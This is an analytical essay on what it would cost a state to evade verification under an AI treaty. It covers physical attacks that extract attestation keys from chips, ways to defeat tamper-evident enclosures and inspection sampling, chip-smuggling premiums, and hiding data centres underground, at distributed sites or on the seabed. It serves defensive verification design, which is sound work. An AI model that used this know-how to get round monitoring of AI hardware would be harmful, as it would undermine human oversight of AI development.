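| Attack | Equipment cost | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia Confidential Computing |
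| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The Battering RAM figure comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap together. Chuang and colleagues report the cost of TEE.fail. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) itemises the parts used in its attack.

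All four attacks target a server's main processor. They matter for AI because an Nvidia AI chip can use its confidential mode only when paired with a processor that has the same capability, and trust in the attestation starts from that processor (*C8s*, 2026). Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI workloads without any protection. But the signing key they extracted was Intel's, so their figure does not measure the cost of extracting one from an AI chip.

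The manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel said Battering RAM and WireTap were outside the scope of its protection and did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that this later attack did not change its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for TEE.fail for the same reason, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from several members of the Battering RAM team. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies also said DDRop fell outside their threat models.

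Nvidia replied less directly, telling Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its chips. Goodin writes that all three companies exclude physical attacks, but he also quotes Nvidia's claim that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

Cost is part of the reason chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Intel told Goodin that full protection against physical attacks on memory would involve significant trade-offs in the total cost of owning a server. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another flaw that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD was able to fix it and issued updates. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no update can correct the weakness behind TEE.fail in processors already sold, and they expect such attacks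 to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Chuang and colleagues built the equipment for this kind of attack from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put its cost at about $170,000, and some firms that relied on the technology had argued that attackers would need a laboratory and expensive instruments. The earlier figure was only an upper bound on the cost, but the firms had treated it as a barrier to attackers.

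### Research, equipment and work per chip

A headline figure such as "$159" can easily be mistaken for the full cost of an attack, which also includes discovering the attack and applying it to each machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues state that their figure excludes research and assembly labour.

Research was probably by far the largest cost. The DDRop paper has nine authors from three universities and Google. If each spent 300 hours on it, at the $250 an hour used earlier for expert labour, the research cost $675,000, over 4,000 times as much as the parts. A later attacker would avoid most of that expense because the team has published its designs. Nobody has yet publicly attacked a treaty's own monitoring chip, so the inspected state would have to pay for that research itself or steal the results.

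Attacking each machine seems to take little work on present hardware. *WireTap attack steals Intel SGX attestation keys via DDR4 interposer*, a news aggregator's summary, says WireTap took about 45 minutes to extract a key, and Goodin calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack. At $250 an hour, labour would cost about $190 per machine for WireTap and $12.50 for TEE.fail. Even for 100,000 machines, the totals would be $18.75 million and $1.25 million. These times may not include opening and closing the machine.

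Let F be everything that the attacker pays once (the research and any equipment it can reuse), v the cost of applying the attack to one chip, and n the number of chips. The total is

F + n·v.

Equipment that has to stay in each machine belongs in v. At $159 apiece, devices for 100,000 machines would cost $15.9 million.

### One key for all chips, or one for each

Suppose a treaty's designers must choose between two chip designs (the costs here are invented). In the shared-key design, every chip relies on the same well-protected secret. Extracting that secret costs $5 million, after which defeating attestation on each further chip costs $10, for changing its software. In the separate-key design, each chip has its own secret. Researching the first extraction costs $500,000, but a technician must spend eight hours on every chip, at $2,000 per chip.

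| | Shared key | Separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, F | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Cost per chip, v | $10 | $2,000 |
| Total for 1 chip | $5,000,010 | $502,000 |
| Total for 100 chips | $5,001,000 | $700,000 |
| Total for 100,000 chips | $6 million | $200.5 million |

For a violation that uses 100 chips, the shared-key design costs about seven times as much to defeat as the separate-key design. The costs are equal at about 2,260 chips, and at 100,000 chips the separate-key design costs 33 times as much to defeat as the shared-key design. Large-scale AI development uses thousands of chips, and the separate-key design costs more to defeat for most violations of that size.

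A bug bounty or a red-team trial on a single device would point to the wrong choice, because it measures F + v, the fixed cost of an attack plus the cost of applying it to one device. Schechter's condition that a thief must not be able to spread the cost of an attack over many thefts is hard to meet when one key works on every device.

The rating of the separate-key design should also last longer. If better AI tools cut the cost of research to a tenth, F falls to $500,000 for the shared key and $50,000 for separate keys. Defeating 100,000 chips then costs $1.5 million with a shared key but still just over $200 million with separate keys, because faster research does little to shorten the eight hours a technician spends on each chip. That labor totals 800,000 hours, or more than 400 people working for a year, any of whom might reveal the operation.

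Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises confidential transactions, made the weaker choice of giving all the computers that validate them the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key from one machine, which exposed the whole network's secrets. The platform has since restricted membership to a list of known computers.

A stolen attestation key can have a similar effect, because its holder can use it to sign statements for other machines. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but only once somebody notices the theft. In November 2025 Intel revoked the credentials behind a public demonstration by the TEE.fail team and told verifiers to refresh their lists of revoked keys. An inspected state would not publicize its theft, so the verifier would do better to keep a register of which key belongs to which chip. A single stolen key could then not be used to sign statements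 for thousands of chips.

Separate keys alone are not enough. If extracting each key takes three minutes, as Goodin's description of TEE.fail suggests, v is too small to matter to a state. Designers also have to make each chip slow to open, or make it obvious that someone has opened it.

### Enclosures and external devices

The remedies for cloud customers mostly establish that a trustworthy party controls the machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is inside a secure data centre, or accepting only listed processors known to be there. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse machines, and observes that tightly guarded sites resist physical attack better. These measures don't help a verifier when the suspected party runs the site and employs the guards. The protection then has to come with the hardware or from inspectors.

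One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), places a secure processor next to each AI chip. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, this processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. An enclosure would surround it and could destroy the chip if it detected an attempt to open the enclosure. In late 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

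Destroying the chip makes every failed attempt expensive. Let w be the labour for one attempt, q the chance that the enclosure destroys the chip, and K the price of a chip. A success takes 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, so

v = (w + qK)/(1 − q).

If labour costs $2,000 per attempt (w), 30 per cent of attempts destroy the chip (q) and each chip has an assumed price of $30,000, then each chip opened successfully costs about $15,700 (v), nearly eight times the labour cost of one attempt. A state that opened 5,000 chips successfully would also destroy about 2,100 others, and would have to explain the losses to anyone who counted the chips.

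Baker and colleagues describe network taps and sensors that would not depend on the AI chip's own security. Both sides would vet these devices, and some versions could work with insecure chips that are already installed. The state would then have to defeat a device whose designers can make security their main goal.

The device still sits in the inspected state's building and needs its own enclosure. There may also be far fewer devices than chips. If one tap covers 64 chips, a state that wants to use 100,000 chips has to defeat only about 1,560 taps. For the total cost to be the same, opening a tap must cost 64 times as much as opening a chip.

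Like Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues want verification to work even against a determined state, but neither team estimates how much such a state would have to spend to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against states, while Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved engineering problems. A treaty could require the maker of an enclosure to state F, v and the probability that an inspector would notice someone had opened it, and have a red team test all three.

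### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors could not closely examine 100,000 tamper-evident enclosures, but they could examine a random sample. Suppose there are N chips, the state has opened k of them, and an inspector who examines an opened one notices with probability p. If she examines m chips, a small share of the total, the chance that she discovers at least one is about

1 − (1 − pk/N)^m.

The table gives this chance for 100,000 chips and an inspector who notices half of the opened enclosures she examines.

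| Chips the state has opened | 60 chips inspected | 300 chips inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 78% | 99.95% |

If every chip has its own key, a state that wants to use 5,000 chips secretly has to open 5,000 enclosures, and an inspection of 300 chips will almost certainly expose it. If the chips share a key, the state has to open only one enclosure. The other chips show no signs of tampering, so the same inspection has about a 1 in 700 chance of finding the opened enclosure. A shared key therefore removes both the cost per chip and most of the risk of discovery.

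The state can reduce p by working more carefully, which costs more. Suppose that restoring each enclosure raises v from $2,000 to $20,000 and reduces the inspector's chance of noticing from 50 to 5 per cent. With separate keys and 5,000 opened chips, the state's total cost rises from $10.5 million to $100.5 million, and the detection probability for a sample of 300 falls from 99.95 to about 53 per cent. If these are its only two options, $100.5 million is the cost to evade at a detection level of 53 per cent. The verifier could raise the probability to 95 per cent by examining 1,200 chips instead.

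A larger sample doesn't help if p is zero. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM can leave no trace, so inspectors might find no sign of it however many ordinary servers they opened. The enclosure has to record an intrusion in a way the state cannot undo at a reasonable cost, and only trials with skilled attackers can show whether it does.

The formula also assumes that the state cannot predict which chips the inspectors will choose or replace those chips before the inspectors arrive. A state hiding a violation might prefer to refuse the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that other parties could then presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a breach.

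## The cost of hiding AI chips and data centres

Enclosures and inspections protect only the chips that a verifier knows about. An inspected state could break the agreement using undeclared chips, without tampering with its declared ones. It would have to obtain, house and run the undeclared chips without the verifier finding out. Smugglers already sell restricted Nvidia chips in China, so there are observed prices for obtaining them. Estimates of what a secret data centre would require are much rougher, and few are in dollars.

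### What smuggled chips cost

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses indictments and press investigations to estimate how many chips get there anyway. It puts resale prices in China at roughly 1.5 to 2 times what the server's maker charges, and gives both the maker's price and the resale price in two cases.

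| | Chips | Maker's price | Resale price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broker | About 2,000 | About $50 million | $103 million | 2.1 |
| Another broker | 4,800 | About $180 million | $230 million | 1.3 |

The buyers therefore paid about $26,500 extra per chip in one case and $10,400 in the other. Prosecutors have not yet proven most of the allegations in Epoch AI's collection, and some rest only on journalists' interviews with sellers.

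Chip smuggling grew quickly in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July. US prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, although they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, up from 159,000 in 2024. Its estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025 is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

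Other counts are just as uncertain. According to Epoch AI, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found purchase records showing that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The average was about $30,000 per chip, but it covers different models, so it does not show whether the buyers paid a premium.

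### What the premium pays for

Part of the premium covers the smuggler's risk. Suppose a smuggler buys a chip for P and sells it for R, loses a share s of the chips to seizure, and spends m per chip on transport, middlemen and the risk of punishment. The trade is worthwhile only if

(1 − s)R ≥ P + m.

Since m cannot be negative, s can be at most 1 − P/R. If chips resell for 1.5 times the maker's price, smuggling is unprofitable for anyone who expects to lose more than a third of them. At twice the maker's price, the limit is half. For the two brokers in the table, the limits are 51 and 22 per cent. The brokers probably expected to lose much smaller shares than these, because middlemen take a cut and sellers can charge more when chips are scarce.

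Scarcity can change the premium on smuggled chips even if enforcement stays the same. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, and the incentive to smuggle rose. If the government allowed more legal sales, the premium would probably fall, but smuggling would be no harder to detect.

US rules also generally let Chinese buyers rent chips in data centres outside China, which limits what they will pay a smuggler. Selling restricted chips inside China is legal too, so most of the legal risk falls on people elsewhere. An AI agreement that covered rented chips and obliged China to police its own market would remove both advantages.

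Enforcement was also incomplete in mid-2026. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, reported that new US Commerce Department guidance let firms that had bought controlled hardware without a licence keep operating it until further notice. The guidance did not require chipmakers to check that their orders would not go to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. The premium is therefore an observed cost of evasion under these rules, and could be far higher under a treaty with auditors in the chip factories.

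The premium also reflects present smuggling volumes. At an assumed maker's price of $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion, and the premium would add $1.5 billion to $3 billion. But an order that size would equal about a fifth of the total that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled in 2025, and could push up the price.

Once an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, there might be hardly any left to smuggle. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking feasible because only a handful of firms make the essential components (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). A state that expected an agreement would then have to stock up beforehand, so today's premium may be a better guide to the cost of building a hidden stockpile than of adding to it later.

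The detection probability is much less certain than the price. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the diverted chips, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also notes that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. A smuggler who has already been paid may not mind if investigators trace a shipment two years later, but a state that still needs to hide the chips would.

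### How many chips nobody can place

A verifier could start by adding up all the chips that factories have made and looking for those that are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

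Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

A record of who owns a chip doesn't necessarily show where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers sites with only 15 per cent of the chips, although it left out smaller sites on purpose. Ownership records can also be out of date. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that a cloud company in Singapore had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own count of the company's sites came to about 86,000. A register based on sales would list the other 50,000 or so under the company even though it may not have them, but the gap doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them to China.

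Governments could trace more chips than outside researchers can. In the AI 2040 "Plan A" scenario, the United States and China use the customer records of chip companies to find the chips that are not in obvious giant data centres. *Introducing Plan A* reports the scenario team's estimate that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. As a worst case, the scenario assumes that China has hidden the remaining 1.5 per cent and is using them to train a military AI.

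Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025, so 1.5 per cent would be 330,000. It would be more by the time of the scenario's agreement, when the stock would be larger. Buying 330,000 from smugglers at the same assumed price per chip would cost a state $15 billion to $20 billion, including a premium of $5 billion to $10 billion. But the state could also hold back chips it had bought legally, and there is no market price for that.

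A verifier who has traced 98.5 per cent of the world's chips might have a good chance of finding a particular hidden data centre, or almost none, so the figure is not a detection probability. Chips go missing in batches, because one false or incomplete record can cover thousands of them. If each chip instead had an independent 98.5 per cent chance of being traceable, the chance that even two chips both escaped would be about 1 in 4,400, and no large cluster could stay hidden.

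According to the scenario, such a project would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage, so the verifier would have a long time to find it. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent each year, independently of other years, the chance of discovery within ten years is about 40 per cent. At 20 per cent a year, it is about 89 per cent.

The decade depends on what the other projects are doing. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast episode about the scenario reports that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with declared ones. Under an agreement that stopped AI development everywhere, there would be no declared projects to keep pace with, and the same hidden chips might put their owner ahead. *Introducing Plan A* also warns that chips and algorithms keep improving, and that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, two states that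 do not trust each other can no longer make such a deal work.

### The size at which satellites stop helping

Hidden chips need a building, and a large data centre is easy to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the size below which each detection method stops working, which they call the enforcement breaking point. For satellites, they put it at about 10 megawatts (MW), the power used by roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This table gives their findings for undisguised facilities.

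| H100-equivalents | Power | Known data centres at least this large | Satellite detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | No distinguishing feature |

Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more candidates to check. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those customers. The agreement on superintelligence discussed at the start requires states to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites become unreliable below about 600 times that threshold.

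The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one test, in which software that classifies satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent check among other tools, which seems reasonable.

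Deliberate concealment makes verification harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain and do not estimate the cost of concealment.

A state could also spread its training over many small, unregistered sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this possibility for the same superintelligence agreement, which MIRI researchers drafted. The paper simulates such training, then adds a memory limit to tighten the definition of a cluster that must be registered. In the simulation, this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model this way and requires five times as many sites.

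The extra sites probably matter more than the extra money. Suppose each site has a 0.01 per cent chance per year of exposing the operation, perhaps through a technician's report. The chance that at least one site does so within a year is 33 per cent with 4,000 sites and 86 per cent with 20,000. The 0.01 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the sites are independent, but it shows how a rule that less than doubles a violator's costs can greatly increase the chance of discovery. A verifier who judged the new rule only by its effect on cost would undervalue it.

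MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a state could keep such an operation secret, since technicians would be visiting each of its tens of thousands of sites. However, the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales that no one has tried, and the post summarizes a report that MIRI had not yet published.

### A data centre on the seabed

A state with plenty of money might instead choose an unusual location, such as the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider an undersea training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The processors alone would draw about 70 MW. Servers and network equipment would bring the total to about 150 MW, and newer, denser hardware could bring it to 200 MW.

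The state would need 75 to 100 sealed capsules of 2 MW each. Nobody has independently verified an underwater capsule that large. Microsoft's capsule, which ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 0.24 MW and held 864 servers without any graphics processors. Even so, Teague and colleagues do not expect power or cooling to be the main problem, because existing submarine cables can carry much more than 200 MW and cold seawater helps with cooling.

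Maintenance is the main problem. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour. Not all interruptions would need a technician, but much routine work does, such as cleaning or reconnecting optical links. Microsoft reported that fewer than one per cent of its underwater servers failed over two years, an eighth of the rate on land. The sealed, dry atmosphere that helped the servers would not reduce failures in the optical links.

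In current designs, a failed part stays broken until a ship raises the whole capsule. One company claims it could retrieve a capsule in 4 to 16 hours, but it has not demonstrated this at scale. A state could instead install spare hardware and route around failures, but this would cause a severe delay.

Teague and colleagues do not estimate these costs in dollars. If the state installed 30 per cent more chips than it needs, the extra 30,000 would cost $900 million at the maker's price assumed above, or $1.35 billion to $1.8 billion from smugglers. The state would also have to obtain them in secret. Work at sea, such as laying cables and lowering the capsules, could add even more. Teague and colleagues think it is plausibly the largest extra cost compared with building on land.

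They conclude that only a well-resourced state could overcome these obstacles, and that doing so would make sense only if the state cared more about concealment than about cost or performance. A company would have no reason to build such a facility, so one designed for evasion should look different from a commercial one.

### The most expensive site is not the best hidden

Teague and colleagues find that a state paying this much for concealment would get a very well hidden data centre only once the site was running. Its heat would probably not show up on satellite images unless the water was shallow and calm. Underwater microphones might pick up its electrical equipment, but only from within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, which is usually inside the state's own territorial waters. The sound would also be hard to distinguish from that of a wind farm or a pumping station.

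Detection is much more likely while the state is building the site. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to building the capsules, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Satellites can watch the shipyards and track the ships. Ships would probably also keep returning to the same place to make the frequent repairs for as long as the site operated.

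Teague and colleagues compare an underwater data centre with hidden data centres on land, either underground or in ordinary industrial buildings. Both land options would be much easier to maintain, and an industrial building would be the easiest option overall. Finished data centres may be easier to find on land, but Teague and colleagues think the difficulty of hiding construction at sea probably outweighs this. They therefore think a violator is less likely to choose the underwater site, which would also cost more.

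This comparison is a judgement, with no probabilities or prices for any of the sites. It also depends on when the verifier starts looking. If the state finished the underwater site before the agreement began, nobody may have been watching the ships and shipyards. The site could then be harder to find than one on land, at least until it needed repairs.

An expensive plan lies on the curve D(b) only if it is less likely to be detected than every cheaper plan. If Teague and colleagues are right, the underwater site may not meet this condition, because the extra money would go towards repairs and engineering problems that a site on land would not have. An analyst who ranked sites by cost could therefore be wrong to expect the most secrecy from the underwater one.

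The same is true of the cost to evade. Suppose a hidden site on land costs $5 billion and has a 40 per cent chance of detection, while an underwater site costs $10 billion and has a 50 per cent chance. The cost of getting the chance of detection down to 50 per cent is $5 billion, because the site on land is already below that. The $10 billion estimate for the underwater site is correct but does not affect the rating.

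### Spending that leaves evidence

Spending on concealment can also reveal a project. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order for 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed them properly. C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. C4ADS notes that this is a tiny share of the trade, but one traced shipment can lead investigators to a supplier and its other customers.

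The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's military published over three years, and reports that the military is acquiring advanced US chips. A secret project would not publish its tenders, so these records of ordinary military buying don't show how much a careful violator would reveal.

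A covert project also needs people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring and chip rentals in financial data. It estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills that matter for frontier AI, few enough that a rival might notice if some disappeared from public view.

The same paper proposes rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a US programme for securities fraud that has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards offer one way to estimate the cost of keeping accomplices silent. If 500 people know about a project and each could claim $10 million for reporting it, a state that relied on money alone would have to pay them up to $5 billion in total. It might spend much less if it used threats or appealed to patriotism. Paying technicians millions of dollars each might also attract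 attention.

Suppose a hidden site has an 80 per cent chance of detection if the state spends nothing on concealment, and each $100 million it spends halves this chance. Suppose also that each $100 million has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the project through purchases, payments or staff. This example uses invented figures and treats the chances as independent.

| Spent on concealment | Site found | Spending noticed | Either |
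|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| $100 million | 40% | 10% | 46% |
| $200 million | 20% | 19% | 35% |
| $300 million | 10% | 27% | 34% |
| $400 million | 5% | 34% | 38% |
| $500 million | 2.5% | 41% | 42% |

The state is least likely to be detected if it spends $300 million. Spending more makes the site harder to find, but the spending itself exposes the project more often than the extra concealment protects it. D(b) stays at 34 per cent for any larger budget, because the state can leave the rest unspent. No amount of this kind of spending will bring the detection probability below 30 per cent, so the cost to evade at that level does not exist.

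Now suppose the verifier gets better at following money, and each $100 million spent on concealment has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the project. The state's best choice is then to spend $200 million, which leaves a 49 per cent chance of detection. The violation has become riskier, but the state spends $100 million less on hiding it, so the regime would look weaker if judged by how much violators spend on concealment.

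## How a state's budget changes the comparison

Criminal gangs and most companies could not spend $300 million to hide a project, but a large government perhaps could. Scher and Thiergart assume that states could spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on subverting verification. They consider an opponent that is one of the most advanced states and has physical access to the chips. They also warn against inferring too much from commercial choices, since a company may prefer one method because it saves some money, but a government could still use the more expensive one.

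They therefore want verification and enforcement to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take over 25 years. They add that weaker measures could still be useful, especially in combination. Their example measures cost in time instead of dollars, although a state could shorten the run somewhat by buying more chips if it could do so unnoticed.

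### Five levels of attacker

Scher and Thiergart take their description of the opponent from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND on protecting trained AI models from theft. It sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity (OC).

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
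| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal group |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The budgets have not changed since 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework from trained models to the ideas behind them and lengthened the list of attack methods from 38 to 44, but reprinted the five definitions unchanged. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design, using proven technology, for data centres that could protect AI models from the most advanced states. The owner of such a data centre wants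 it to be secure, but an inspected state may not.

RAND consulted experts to develop the levels and interviewed 32 people for the study. The experts agreed much more about what attackers at the first three levels can do than about OC4 and OC5, so the estimates are least certain for the states that matter most to an AI agreement. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

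An attacker's level depends on skill and time as well as money. The equipment for TEE.fail, one of the attacks on attestation, cost less than $1,000 and would fit an OC1 budget, but a hobbyist with a few days would not have invented the attack. At the top of the scale, the budgets look low for the staff involved. Employing 100 people for a year at the $250 an hour used earlier for expert labour would cost $48 million, nearly five times the OC4 budget. Either states pay their experts far less than the market rate, or RAND's budgets leave out most of the salaries.

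Frontier AI development can cost more than even an OC5 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. (DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of one model.) The $1.6 billion estimate dates from January 2025, so a leading developer probably spends more now. A secret project could be even larger. The "Plan A" scenario implies that China might hide 330,000 chips, which would cost $15 billion to $20 billion from smugglers. A full OC5 operation to protect that project would add only 5 to 7 per cent to that cost.

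### When $270 million matters

The earlier decision rule shows how much difference the cost of evasion makes. Suppose that an undetected violation is worth $10 billion to the inspected state (V), that being caught would cost it $20 billion (L), and that evasion costs $270 million (b). All three figures are invented. The state violates if its detection probability is below

(V − b)/(V + L).

If evasion cost nothing, the violation would stop being worthwhile for the state at a detection probability of 10/30, or 33.3 per cent. At the assumed cost of $270 million, the break-even point is 9.73/30, or 32.4 per cent. The cost therefore changes the state's decision only if the detection probability lies between those two figures. Every further $300 million lowers the break-even point by one percentage point, so an OC5 budget of $1 billion would lower it to 30 per cent. If there were no chance of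 detection, evasion would have to cost $10 billion to deter the state, 37 times the assumed figure.

The effect of spending on detection probability matters far more. The table shows the state's expected gain, (1 − D)V − DL − b, at each level of spending for the two imaginary layers compared at the start, using the same V and L. Spending sharply reduced the detection probability of layer A but hardly changed that of layer B.

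| Spending on evasion | Expected gain under layer A | Expected gain under layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$17 billion | −$11 billion |
| $10 million | −$14 billion | −$9.5 billion |
| $100 million | +$0.9 billion | −$8.1 billion |
| $1 billion | +$6 billion | −$7.5 billion |

Layer B deters the state at every budget shown, while layer A stops deterring it once the state can spend $100 million. For a large state, evading layer A costs little compared with the prize.

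The cost to evade matters more when exposure carries a smaller penalty. In the next table, V stays at $10 billion and L varies. The last column gives the cost that would deter the state if the verifier could achieve only a 20 per cent chance of detection.

| Loss if caught (L) | Break-even detection, free evasion | Break-even detection, $270 million | Cost needed if detection is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
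| Nothing | 100% | 97.3% | $8 billion |
| $1 billion | 90.9% | 88.5% | $7.8 billion |
| $20 billion | 33.3% | 32.4% | $4 billion |
| $40 billion | 20% | 19.5% | None |
| $100 billion | 9.1% | 8.8% | None |

If detection brings a loss of $40 billion or more, a 20 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter the state even if evasion is free. If detection brings no such loss, a state that is caught forfeits only the prize, and deterrence depends mostly on the cost of evasion. A government already under heavy sanctions might be in that position, as might one whose rivals depend on it too much to punish it. Schechter and Smith similarly argue that terrorists are likely to believe they have less to lose from being caught than thieves do. They also note that a fine deters nobody in a country where the courts cannot impose it.

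Late discovery makes the penalty matter even more, because the state keeps the prize. If L is $1 billion and discovery is certain but comes after the training run finishes, evasion would have to cost $9 billion to deter the state. The agreement then depends almost entirely on the cost of evasion, and $270 million is far too little.

The same $270 million cost does deter violations when the potential gain is small. If evasion were free, a company that expects to gain $300 million from a violation, and has nothing else to lose, would go ahead at any detection probability below 100 per cent. With the $270 million cost included, it is deterred once the detection probability reaches 10 per cent.

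### Why a state may not pay the market price

These calculations take the cost of evasion as known, but adding up market prices may give the wrong figure for a state. RAND gives the example of a Chrome browser exploit estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that routinely builds such tools can use them many times, so one more operation costs it much less than creating the capability.

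Leaked budget documents give some idea of how much the United States spent on buying hacking tools and how much it made itself. The Daily Herald's *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, a reprint of a 2013 *Washington Post* article, reports that the NSA designed most of its own implants, the software it leaves in foreign machines. That year it set aside $25.1 million for "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities" from private sellers. Its programme for breaking into foreign networks, code-named GENIE, had a budget of $652 million, 26 times as much. The documents do not show how many flaws the agency found itself, but broker prices clearly cover only a small part of such a programme's spending.

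A state can also get flaws by law. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes regulations on flaws in network products that three Chinese government bodies issued in July 2021. According to The Record, any business operating in China must report coding flaws to a government agency before fixing or publishing them. The Record adds, citing Cary and Del Rosso's research, that the state's hackers then receive the reports and exploit the flaws. The Hacker News (2021) reported that the same regulations forbid the sale of previously unknown flaws, so a flaw found in China has no lawful market price.

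The deadline for reporting a flaw is two days, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists reporting as a current duty. The law firm Linklaters notes that the duty applies to the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies, which could be fined for failing to report. A reported flaw still has to be turned into a working exploit, and the maker may fix it within weeks. But the state pays little more than the cost of running the reporting system, whereas a broker's customer might pay millions. It is unclear whether the present rules would cover a treaty's monitoring devices, but a government could extend them if they did not.

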